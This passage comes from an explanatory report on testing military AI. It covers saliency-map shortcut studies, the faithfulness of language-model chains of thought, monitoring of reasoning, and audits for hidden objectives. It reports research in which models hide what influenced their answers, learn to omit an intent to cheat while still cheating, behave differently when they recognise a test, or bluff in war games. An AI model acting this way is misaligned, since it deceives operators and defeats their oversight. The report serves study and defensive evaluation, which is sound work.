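| Gradient map | Which points would change the score most if they changed slightly? | The parameters |
| Grad-CAM | Where are the patterns that raise the score for this class? | The parameters |
| LIME | Which patches best predict the score when random patches are hidden? | The ability to submit images and read scores |
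| Counterfactual | What small, realistic change would flip the answer? | A way to edit images realistically |

### The photographer's tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues reported the best-known success in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). The title refers to a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions, and could not answer when it couldn't see the face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

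Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with an older kind of statistical classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The famous horse example is about the older classifier, although people often tell it as a story about a neural network. The two did almost equally well on horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above the rest) of 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

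The researchers made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, and so on until every pixel has a share. For some pictures, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map highlighted a photographer's copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

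Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

Inspecting maps one by one is laborious, so the team also wrote a program, SpRAy, that groups similar maps. It found four groups among the older classifier's horse pictures. The classifier relied on horses and riders in one group, on hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings in another, and on the tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures. Using SpRAy, the researchers also found a shortcut in the neural network that they had missed when inspecting the maps themselves. The software that made the pictures square had filled the margins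 by repeating the pixels at the edge. In pictures of aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue borders, which the network used as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing how the software filled the margins strongly affected the network's output.

Grouping works less well for other cues. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that shortcuts often appear in different places in different pictures. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy had trouble with complex cues and with data in which very few examples break the association. An army that photographed nearly all its tanks on sand has that kind of data.

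### Two opposite readings of the same radar data

Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network that classified MSTAR images with 97.6% accuracy. According to Shaya, they found that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. They also reported accuracy of 97.2% on the target alone and 77.0% on the shadow alone, so the clutter was not necessary for a high score.

Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022), in *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*, studied a network trained on the same collection and concluded the opposite from their maps, that it used only the target and that clutter "plays no role". (SHAP estimates Shapley values.) Both results could be true, because networks trained on the same data can rely on different cues. But given the other evidence about MSTAR, it would be surprising if clutter had no effect at all, and a map that marks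 the target is weak evidence that it has none. Replacing the clutter and counting how many answers change would be a much stronger test.

Some researchers judge a map by whether it falls on the target, but this assumes that the network uses the target, which is what the tester is trying to find out. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM marked the background in some radar images, and suggests that this happened because of the unusual way radar forms images. The paper favors a new method whose maps cover the target. But if the network really was using the background, Grad-CAM's maps were more accurate, and a tester who switched to the new method would have missed the problem.

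### Maps that hardly depend on the network

A map can look right even when the network has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output. The damaged network could no longer recognise anything, so a map that explained its answers should have changed a great deal. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same, and so did maps that combined it with Grad-CAM.

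In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new pictures, these networks did no better than chance. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit, which an analyst could easily have mistaken for a sensible explanation. Maps that multiply the gradient by the input also kept the outline of the object, because the outline comes from the picture itself. The researchers compared the maps that changed least to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without a trained network.

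*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the test depends on the pictures used. If a picture contains only one object, almost any map will mark it. When the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation marked that object and passed the test. Failing the original test is therefore a reason for caution about a method, but it doesn't prove that the method is useless for every task.

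A more recent experiment casts doubt on methods with a better reputation. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) recreated the case of the photographer's tag under controlled conditions. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so it was useless as a cue. The third had no watermarks.

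The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their probability of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark was unrelated to the animal. But five mapping methods, including two forms of the one Lapuschkin and colleagues had used, marked the watermark in all three cases. It received about twice the average importance even in networks that had never seen a watermark in training. Whether a picture contained the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the watermark's importance, compared with 2% to 3% for whether it had been a useful or useless cue.

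Much of the effect comes from brightness. Clark and colleagues reversed the coding of the pictures, so that high numbers stood for dark points. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed equally well, but two of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area would have had without it. This is the drawback of multiplying by the input, which assigns no importance to a point whose value is zero. The problem is a particular concern for radar images, where a vehicle is bright and its shadow nearly black.

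These results mean that the map alone could not have established the finding about the horses. The finding still holds because removing and adding the tag changed the classifier's answers.

### Cues that nobody suspected

Testers most need help with cues they don't suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations provide it. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a cue in one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur of the background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they checked that adding it to pictures from other classes changed more than 85% of the answers to the class with the cue. In the normal networks they used for comparison, the figure was below 10%.

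When the picture contained the tag, maps from the networks that relied on it marked it. But maps from normal networks often marked it too, so a tester could have rejected a sound network. When the picture didn't contain the tag, the maps gave little indication that anything was wrong. The blur was hard to detect in any case, since it has no outline and covers the whole background.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Without explanations, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a planted cue was 4. With explanations, it was 3 among people who didn't know about the possible cues, so they were somewhat more cautious but didn't reject the classifier. Among people who had been told what to look for, only those who used a concept-based method rejected it,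 with a median of 2. This method measures how strongly an output depends on a concept for which the user supplies examples, such as pictures of tags, so the user must already suspect a particular cue.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It evaluates them by comparing explanations from networks that rely on a cue with explanations from networks that don't. But a tester who receives one finished network from a contractor has no version without the cue to compare it with.

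Maps are also poor at explaining mistakes caused by a missing cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch the researchers had added to the training pictures. When it misclassified a picture without the patch, there was no patch for Grad-CAM to mark. If a detector misses a tank because there is no sand under it, the map will likewise show only what is in the picture, so the tester has to look at the training pictures to find the cue.

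#### A test at new hospitals

A map that showed an operator which answers to distrust would be useful even if it didn't identify the cue. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested this on chest X-rays in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). They trained two networks on images from one American hospital and tested them on images from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, which gave 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were wrong, so a reliable warning would have been valuable.

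The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, but this did almost nothing to help separate correct findings from wrong ones beyond what the network's own confidence could do. For one of the networks in Hanoi, 56.6% of reported findings were wrong. Keeping the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it only to 50.3%. Once the researchers had allowed for confidence, the same network's more concentrated maps went with slightly more mistakes at the original hospital but fewer in Hanoi. A rule for reading the maps developed at the original hospital would therefore have made things worse in Hanoi.

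The Grad-CAM maps of both networks changed when the researchers randomised the parameters. Passing that test shows that a map depends on the network, but not that people can use it to find the network's mistakes. The study is about medicine, but Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, report a similar problem from Dutch defence research. They find that explanations in target recognition are sensitive to the model, the training data and the context, and often get worse when the data change.

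### DARPA's programme and military testing

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran an Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to develop models that people could understand, without giving up much accuracy, and explanations to help users judge when to trust a system. In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's former manager David Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their answers. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could hinder users.

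One product of the programme was the Explainable AI Toolkit, a collection of software maintained by the company Kitware. Its component for making explanation maps of images is now part of the Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, which provides software for testing AI models. Many of the component's methods hide parts of an image and record how the model's output changes, so testers can use them on a contractor's model without seeing its parameters. The component's availability doesn't show how often testers use it or whether it has found a shortcut in a fielded system.

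The Pentagon has also tried removing whole sources of information instead of patches of a picture. Nextgov's *Opening up DOD's AI black box* describes experiments in which groups of human analysts and AI systems had to locate an object such as a ship. Officials then took away their sources one by one and observed how their conclusions and confidence changed. If a system's answer stays the same when it loses the radar data but changes when it loses one intelligence report, officials know to check that report.

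### Confirming the cue

A map can suggest a cue, but the tester has to confirm it by changing the input. In the range marker example, the tester first replaces the marker with grass copied from elsewhere in the picture. The score falls from 6.0 to 2.6, almost as far as with the grey square, so the grey square was not the main cause of the earlier drop. The tester then adds the marker to a picture of a truck. The score rises from −1.5 to 1.9, and the detector reports a tank. A plain white board of the same size raises the score only to −1.3, so the detector is responding to something more specific than a white object.

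A single picture could be an exception, so the tester should repeat the changes on many pictures and count how often the answer changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their planted cues. The tester should both add and remove the marker, because a detector may report a tank whenever it sees the marker and still recognise most tanks without it. It also helps to make some of these changes on pictures where the map did not highlight the marker, since the map may have missed it.

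The kind of change made to the image matters, because a network can have a good reason to use the background. Suppose the vehicle's part of a radar image has a brightness of 8, of which 5 comes from the vehicle and 3 from the ground, and a network subtracts the brightness of the surrounding ground to get 5. A gradient map will mark the ground, and blacking out the ground changes the result from 8 − 3 = 5 to 8 − 0 = 8, so both tests seem to show a shortcut. But if the same vehicle stands on brighter ground, with a brightness of 6, the network still gets the correct result, 11 − 6 = 5. Only this realistic change shows that the network was using the ground to correct its measurement of the vehicle. Clark and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a network must account for a watermark to recognize the animal behind it.

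A map shows where a cue is, but not what it is. If the turret is the brightest part of the map, the network may be responding to its shape, its paint or the mud from one exercise. To find out, the tester can photograph the same tank after a wash and again after a new coat of paint.

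## Checking the reasons a language model gives

Unlike a vehicle classifier, a language model can explain its output in words. Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning before the answer, and an operator can also ask for a justification afterwards. But a model generates these explanations as it generates any other text, by continuing a passage, and they may leave out something that determined the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation matches what produced the output.

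In *Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War is an Illusion*, an article for MIT Technology Review, the neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) imagines an AI system that recommends a strike on a munitions site. The target is lawful, but the system counts damage to a nearby hospital as an advantage, perhaps because rescue crews would be busy there while the munitions burned. The operator would see a legitimate target and a good chance of success, and might know from a map that the hospital was there, but would not see that damaging it was part of the system's reason for recommending the strike.

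Maoz invented this case, so it is not evidence that any real system has worked this way. In this case, an explanation would have to tell the operator that the plan depended on harm to the hospital. The law of war treats such harm as something to avoid, and an operator who knew the plan depended on it would reject the plan. An explanation that mentioned only the munitions would be accurate but incomplete, and it would mislead the operator.

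### Language models in military use

The best-known public example is Anthropic's model Claude, which US forces used within the Maven Smart System in the war on Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

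Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (US Central Command) describes a smaller role for Claude. Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than any language model. According to this account, Claude helps coordinate Maven's other components and gives the operator a simpler way to use them, but does not directly recommend targets.

Both accounts may be right, since Klare describes what the whole system can do and Defense One describes Claude's share of the work. But even an interface can affect the result. If an officer asks for the most important air-defence sites and a language model turns the request into a database search, the list depends on how the model interpreted "important".

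Neither account gives the instructions Claude received, how often its output was wrong, or whether operators could read its reasoning. It is also unclear whether AI contributed to the strike on a school in Minab. Klare reports that by May 2026 the US military had barred Anthropic for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. What the military learned about Claude's mistakes may not apply to the replacements.

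In the spring of 2026, a chatbot's mistake nearly led to a military operation. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) revealed that a report had wrongly described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises what CNN's sources said. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board before officials checked the report closely and found the error.

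CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, found the story believable. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026), she says that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data, but AI makes it easier to be confident with "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from".

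The officials had a chance to catch this mistake because the answer was wrong. If the ship had happened to carry nuclear components, the same faulty inference would have produced an accurate report, and the analyst would probably have trusted the chatbot more the next time.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't find out the true reason for a model's answer, so they introduce one themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, because nothing else in the question is different. The researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

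Suppose an analyst asks which of four ports a ship is heading for, and the model answers B. The analyst then adds a line listing port C to the file's header, and the model now answers C. Its reasoning discusses the ship's speed and fuel but not the header. The reasoning seems sensible, so someone who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that the header had influenced it.

The usual measure counts only the answers that the hint changed:

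faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all answers changed by the hint

If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, the rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The other 60 answers don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them. Some answers might have changed by chance. If five of the 30 changes without a mention happened this way, the rate is 10 out of 35, or 29%.

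Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading features to questions, such as an answer attributed to an expert, or examples in which the position of the correct option followed a pattern. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these features systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

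Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. Chen and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful explanations were longer on average than faithful ones, so an operator should not assume an explanation is complete because it is long and careful.

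Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose parameters are available to download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of the runs with a hint. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did, so a buyer cannot assume that a larger model's explanations are more faithful.

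Models acknowledged influential hints least often when the hints appealed to the user's opinion (53.9%) or to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%). Both influences are common in staff work. An officer may mention which target they expect to top the list, or ask for an update to an assessment the model wrote the day before. The model may then repeat the expected or earlier conclusion and support it with reasons that had little to do with how it reached that conclusion.

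The percentages depend on how acknowledgements are scored. Young had earlier applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 answers, and the resulting rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A supplier's claim that its model is ten points more faithful than a competitor's therefore means little unless both were scored with the same method. The questions came from general-knowledge and science exams with four options each, so an armed force can't use the rates to predict how often a model will hide an influence on a targeting recommendation.

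Researchers can also edit a model's reasoning and observe whether its final answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. If a model gives the same answer after the second half of its reasoning is removed, the answer did not depend on that half. How much the reasoning mattered varied considerably between tasks, so a good result on arithmetic doesn't show that a model's reasoning about an enemy commander's intentions will be faithful.

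### Monitoring incomplete reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, argues that written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour even if it doesn't fully describe the model's computation, as long as signs of the misbehaviour appear in the text often enough. The researchers had one model monitor another that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and final output.

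Young's results also support reading the reasoning. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning. A keyword can also appear in a passage that rejects the hint. Whatever the reason for the gap, an operator whose screen shows only the final answer would miss most of the mentions.

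A model may be more likely to mention an influence in its chain of thought if that influence looks harmful. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this pattern holds more widely, a monitor would have a fair chance of finding an explicit reference to harming a hospital, but would be much less likely to find that a model had ranked a target highly because the report about it was well formatted.

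Training can make a model's written reasoning look better but less useful for monitoring. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards that encouraged them to exploit hints. The models used the hints more, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to leave the intention out, but often kept cheating. A military customer should therefore ask whether the supplier rewarded or penalised the content of the chain of thought during training.

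The newest models may write out less of their reasoning for a monitor to read. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had already found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The favourable results from 2025 came from models that had to write down more of their intermediate steps, so a monitor that worked well on those models needs to be tested again on newer ones.

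For some tasks, designers can guarantee that part of the explanation shows how the answer was produced. Lyu and colleagues had a language model translate each question into a short program, which ordinary software then ran to get the answer. An armed force could use this approach to work out which aircraft can reach a target with the fuel available, and an engineer could check every step of the calculation. The language model could still mistranslate the question. The approach also does not suit open-ended judgements, such as whether a convoy is preparing to attack, because nobody can write the whole judgement as a program.

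### Associations that direct questions miss

A model may reject a stereotype when asked about it and still apply it in a task. *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (Bai et al., 2025) investigated this by adapting a method that psychologists use on people who sincerely hold egalitarian beliefs. Models were asked to pair words with names or groups, or to choose between two people for a role, rather than to say whether they agreed with a stereotype. Eight models that did well on explicit bias tests showed stereotyped associations related to race, gender, religion and health. The 21 stereotypes tested included one linking race with weapons.

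Choosing between two names in a word list is very different from assessing an intelligence report, so these results don't show how often such an association would change a military recommendation. An armed force could test that directly by taking 200 intelligence summaries, changing only the names or the religion of the people in them, and comparing the threat scores. If 30 scores rise with one set of names and 4 rise with the other, the names are affecting the output, even if every explanation refers only to phone calls and travel.

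Models' choices in war games also vary with details that should not affect them. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on making such models less aggressive, describes an experiment with five models in which eight simulated countries chose from 27 actions over a 14-day crisis. All five models were prone to escalate suddenly, in some cases to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in the models' decisions. In another experiment the paper describes, models were most aggressive when they played the United States. A planner using such a model to compare options might get different advice after changing only the name of the country.

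*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) recorded what models wrote alongside what they did. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It also had to explain any difference between its prediction and its action. The models sometimes announced peaceful intentions while preparing to attack.

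The announcements were messages to an opponent, so these mismatches are not examples of unfaithful reasoning. The model could discuss a bluff openly in its private text, as in "State Beta may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". The private reasoning could still have been unfaithful if it left out something that affected the choice.

Claude won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to 75%. The number of games was small, but the reversal suggests that a deadline can greatly change how a model plays. A tester could give a model the same position with and without a deadline and, if its chosen action changes, check whether its reasoning mentions the deadline. This would apply the planted-hint method to a decision much closer to military use than an exam question.

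### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's activations (the numbers its units produce) can look for influences that the written reasoning omits. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that computes a score as a weighted sum of the activations, much as a single unit does with its inputs. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as passages that do and do not concern a hospital, and a positive score means the probe has detected the concept. Running a probe takes little compute, but researchers must first think of the concept and collect the examples.

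A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each set of activations from a large dictionary of patterns while using as few of them as possible:

training error = (activations − rebuilt activations)² + λ × total strength of the patterns used

A larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer patterns. In the earlier example of superposition, where three concepts shared two units, the autoencoder could rebuild the reading (0.5, 0.87) from "turret" and "foliage" at full strength and leave "sunlight" at zero. Researchers then work out what each pattern stands for by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

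An attribution graph adds connections between the patterns. It estimates how strongly each one contributed to later patterns and to the answer, which brings it closer to a reason. In Maoz's example, a system that was trying to avoid the hospital would also have to represent it, so the tester needs to know whether the pattern for "hospital" raises or lowers the target's score:

| Contribution to the target's score | System that avoids the hospital | System that counts on the damage |
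|---|---|---|
| Munitions | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Distance from the aircraft | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Hospital | −2.0 | +0.9 |
| **Total** | **1.5** | **4.4** |

A probe for "hospital" would give a positive result for both systems. Tracing the contributions shows the difference, and the tester can confirm it by setting the hospital pattern to zero and rerunning the rest of the calculation. Both totals should then be 3.5. In a real model, thousands of patterns may contribute, and a trained researcher has to decide which belong together.

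Individual units may also be easier to interpret than many researchers thought. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each unit adds to a model's output, not only which texts activate it. One unit was activated by texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and by texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts seemed unrelated, but the unit added "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread over many units, so a tester who could interpret each unit would still have to work out what they represent together.

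#### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's researchers have also trained models to describe activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use three copies of a language model. The first is the model under study, the second writes a description of the first's activations, and the third tries to reconstruct those activations from the description alone. Training rewards the second and third copies for close reconstructions, on the principle that a good description should contain enough information to recover the activations.

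The method does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training. Some still contained clear errors. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which a description referred to words about a white jacket that were not in the text. A reader can catch this mistake by checking the text, but cannot check a false statement about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods.

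The descriptions suggested that Claude models recognised they were being tested more often than their written reasoning showed. In a test of whether a model would take destructive actions while programming, 16% of the descriptions showed signs that the model recognised the test, although its written reasoning never mentioned this. On a standard set of programming problems, the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% in real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training. A military model might likewise respond to some feature of an acceptance test, such as invented place names, and follow the rules more carefully because of it than it would in an operation.

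### Audits of a known hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective they had chosen, then tested whether auditors could uncover it. The model learned to do whatever it had been taught would earn high scores from the software rating its answers, even when users would not want it. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about the objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, questions designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team did not find it, and had access only to the model's answers.

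The result is encouraging for auditors with full access, but much of their success depended on the training data. According to Anthropic, the internal tools that succeeded in earlier versions of this exercise helped mainly by leading the auditor to the data that had caused the behaviour. A military customer may not receive those data, and if the objective arose in some other way, the data may contain no obvious clue.

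In 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with automated auditors that could not see the relevant training data. Auditors that could read translated activations identified the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those without the translations. The translations helped, but auditors that had them still usually failed, even though Anthropic had deliberately given the model a motivation with dozens of visible symptoms.

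At that success rate, a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden motivation. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden motivation of this kind, and an audit detects it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The audit catches 15 of the 100. Of the 985 models that pass, 85 still have the motivation, so passing lowers the probability from 10% to 8.6%. A positive finding is much stronger evidence, provided that another method confirms it.

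Comparing two versions of a model can make the search easier. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared units in further-trained models with the same units in the original versions, and the differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. An army whose contractor has adapted a public model can make the same comparison if it has both sets of parameters. It can then concentrate on what the contractor's training changed, although this won't reveal problems that the public model already had.

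The researchers who build these tools have lowered their ambitions. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that Anthropic's team now focuses on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving more practical, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular problems and measuring whether the tools helped.

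Some people still argue that only internal tools can make powerful systems reliably safe, because a deceptive model could fake its words much more easily than its internal processing. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* rejects this conclusion, which its author once accepted, because the argument holds outside tests to a stricter standard than internal tools. The audit results support this objection, since the internal tools missed the hidden motivation most of the time. Maoz's case also shows that some checks don't need internal tools.

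### The access a military customer needs

A tester could look for the hidden factor in Maoz's example by removing the hospital from the input. Suppose the system scores the munitions site 0.81 and an alternative target 0.74. Without the hospital, the site's score falls to 0.66, and the alternative ranks first. Removing a hospital should leave a target's score unchanged or raise it, so a fall is a strong sign that expected damage to the hospital was raising the site's score. The tester has to remove the hospital from every source the system uses. If it is deleted from the database but remains in a satellite image, the score may not change even though the system relies on it.

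More detailed checks require more from the supplier:

| Check | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Remove a fact or change a name and compare the answers | The ability to run many altered inputs through the exact version in use |
| Plant a hint and read the reasoning | The full chain of thought, not a summary |
| Train a probe | Activations, and labelled examples from military tasks |
| Train a sparse autoencoder or a translator of activations | The parameters and considerable computing power |
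| Trace a behaviour to its source | The training data, and earlier versions of the model |

An ordinary subscription to a commercial model may not provide even the second item, because some models do not show their full reasoning. An armed force can run all but the last check itself, on its own classified network, if the model's parameters are public. Anthropic has released code and ready-made translators for several such models. If the model is closed, the supplier would have to run the internal tools or hand over the parameters, and its staff may not have clearance to see the operational data that produced a suspicious answer.

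Translating activations also takes too much computation to do all the time. The translator generates hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation. At 300 tokens per activation, translating one activation for each token in a 2,000-token briefing would produce 600,000 tokens, far more than an analyst could read. A customer would probably use the translator only to investigate selected recommendations, so the supplier would have to keep the exact inputs and model version for each one.

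A customer without such access may have to rely on an outside review, and should find out what the reviewers saw. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR in October 2026, was based only on Anthropic's own internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic did not remove anything, the reviewers did not change their conclusions, and METR expects different terms in future. But reviewers who work only from a company's report can judge its argument but cannot check the model's activations themselves.

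## Correcting a model or limiting its use

Once testers confirm that a detector relies on the wrong cue, its developers can change the training images, change the training objective, or retrain part of the network. If none of these fixes works well enough, the armed force can restrict the conditions in which it uses the detector.

| Correction | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Collect pictures that break the association | Access to the vehicles | An army can rarely pose an enemy's vehicles |
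| Crop or mask the background | The vehicle's location or outline, in use as well as in training | The crop cuts off useful parts, such as the radar shadow |
| Swap backgrounds in training | Outlines and a stock of other backgrounds | Some of the old ground travels with the vehicle |
| Give rare cases more weight | Labels for the cue as well as the target | The network memorises the rare cases |
| Retrain only the last layer | A small, balanced set of pictures | Some units respond to both target and cue |
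| Penalise reliance on marked regions | Marks showing where the cue is | Nobody can mark off a cue that lies on the target |

### Changing the pictures

The most direct remedy is to add pictures of each vehicle on its unusual background. Suppose the army that photographed tanks on sand and trucks on paving has 500 pictures of each vehicle, including 25 of each on the unusual background. The background's weight is ln(475/25) = 2.94, compared with 1.39 for the vehicle's outline. Adding 100 pictures of tanks on paving and 100 of trucks on sand lowers the background's weight to ln(475/125) = 1.34, so the classifier now follows the outline when the two disagree. Adding 450 of each instead would lower it to zero. The army could also discard pictures until all four combinations of vehicle and background were equally common, but it would keep only 100 of its 1,000 pictures.

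An army cannot pose an enemy's tanks in a chosen setting, such as a paved depot, to collect training images. Simulated images could fill some of the gaps in the training data, but Shaya cautions that simulated and measured radar images still differ. If only the enemy's vehicles were simulated, a network could learn to identify them by signs of simulation rather than by features of the vehicles.

Cropping out the background requires no new images. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, found that two networks performed better on MSTAR the less ground the images showed. They also note that software that cuts out the target may lose some of the target's details, and that a crop of fixed size works only if the target's size is known, which is often not true of enemy vehicles.

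Swapping backgrounds means pasting each vehicle onto many kinds of ground, so that the ground no longer predicts the label. This requires an accurate outline of each vehicle. The outlines that Li and colleagues used for MSTAR came from computer models of the vehicles and did not always match the radar images. An outline that is slightly too large carries a strip of the original ground into every new picture.

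### Changing what training rewards

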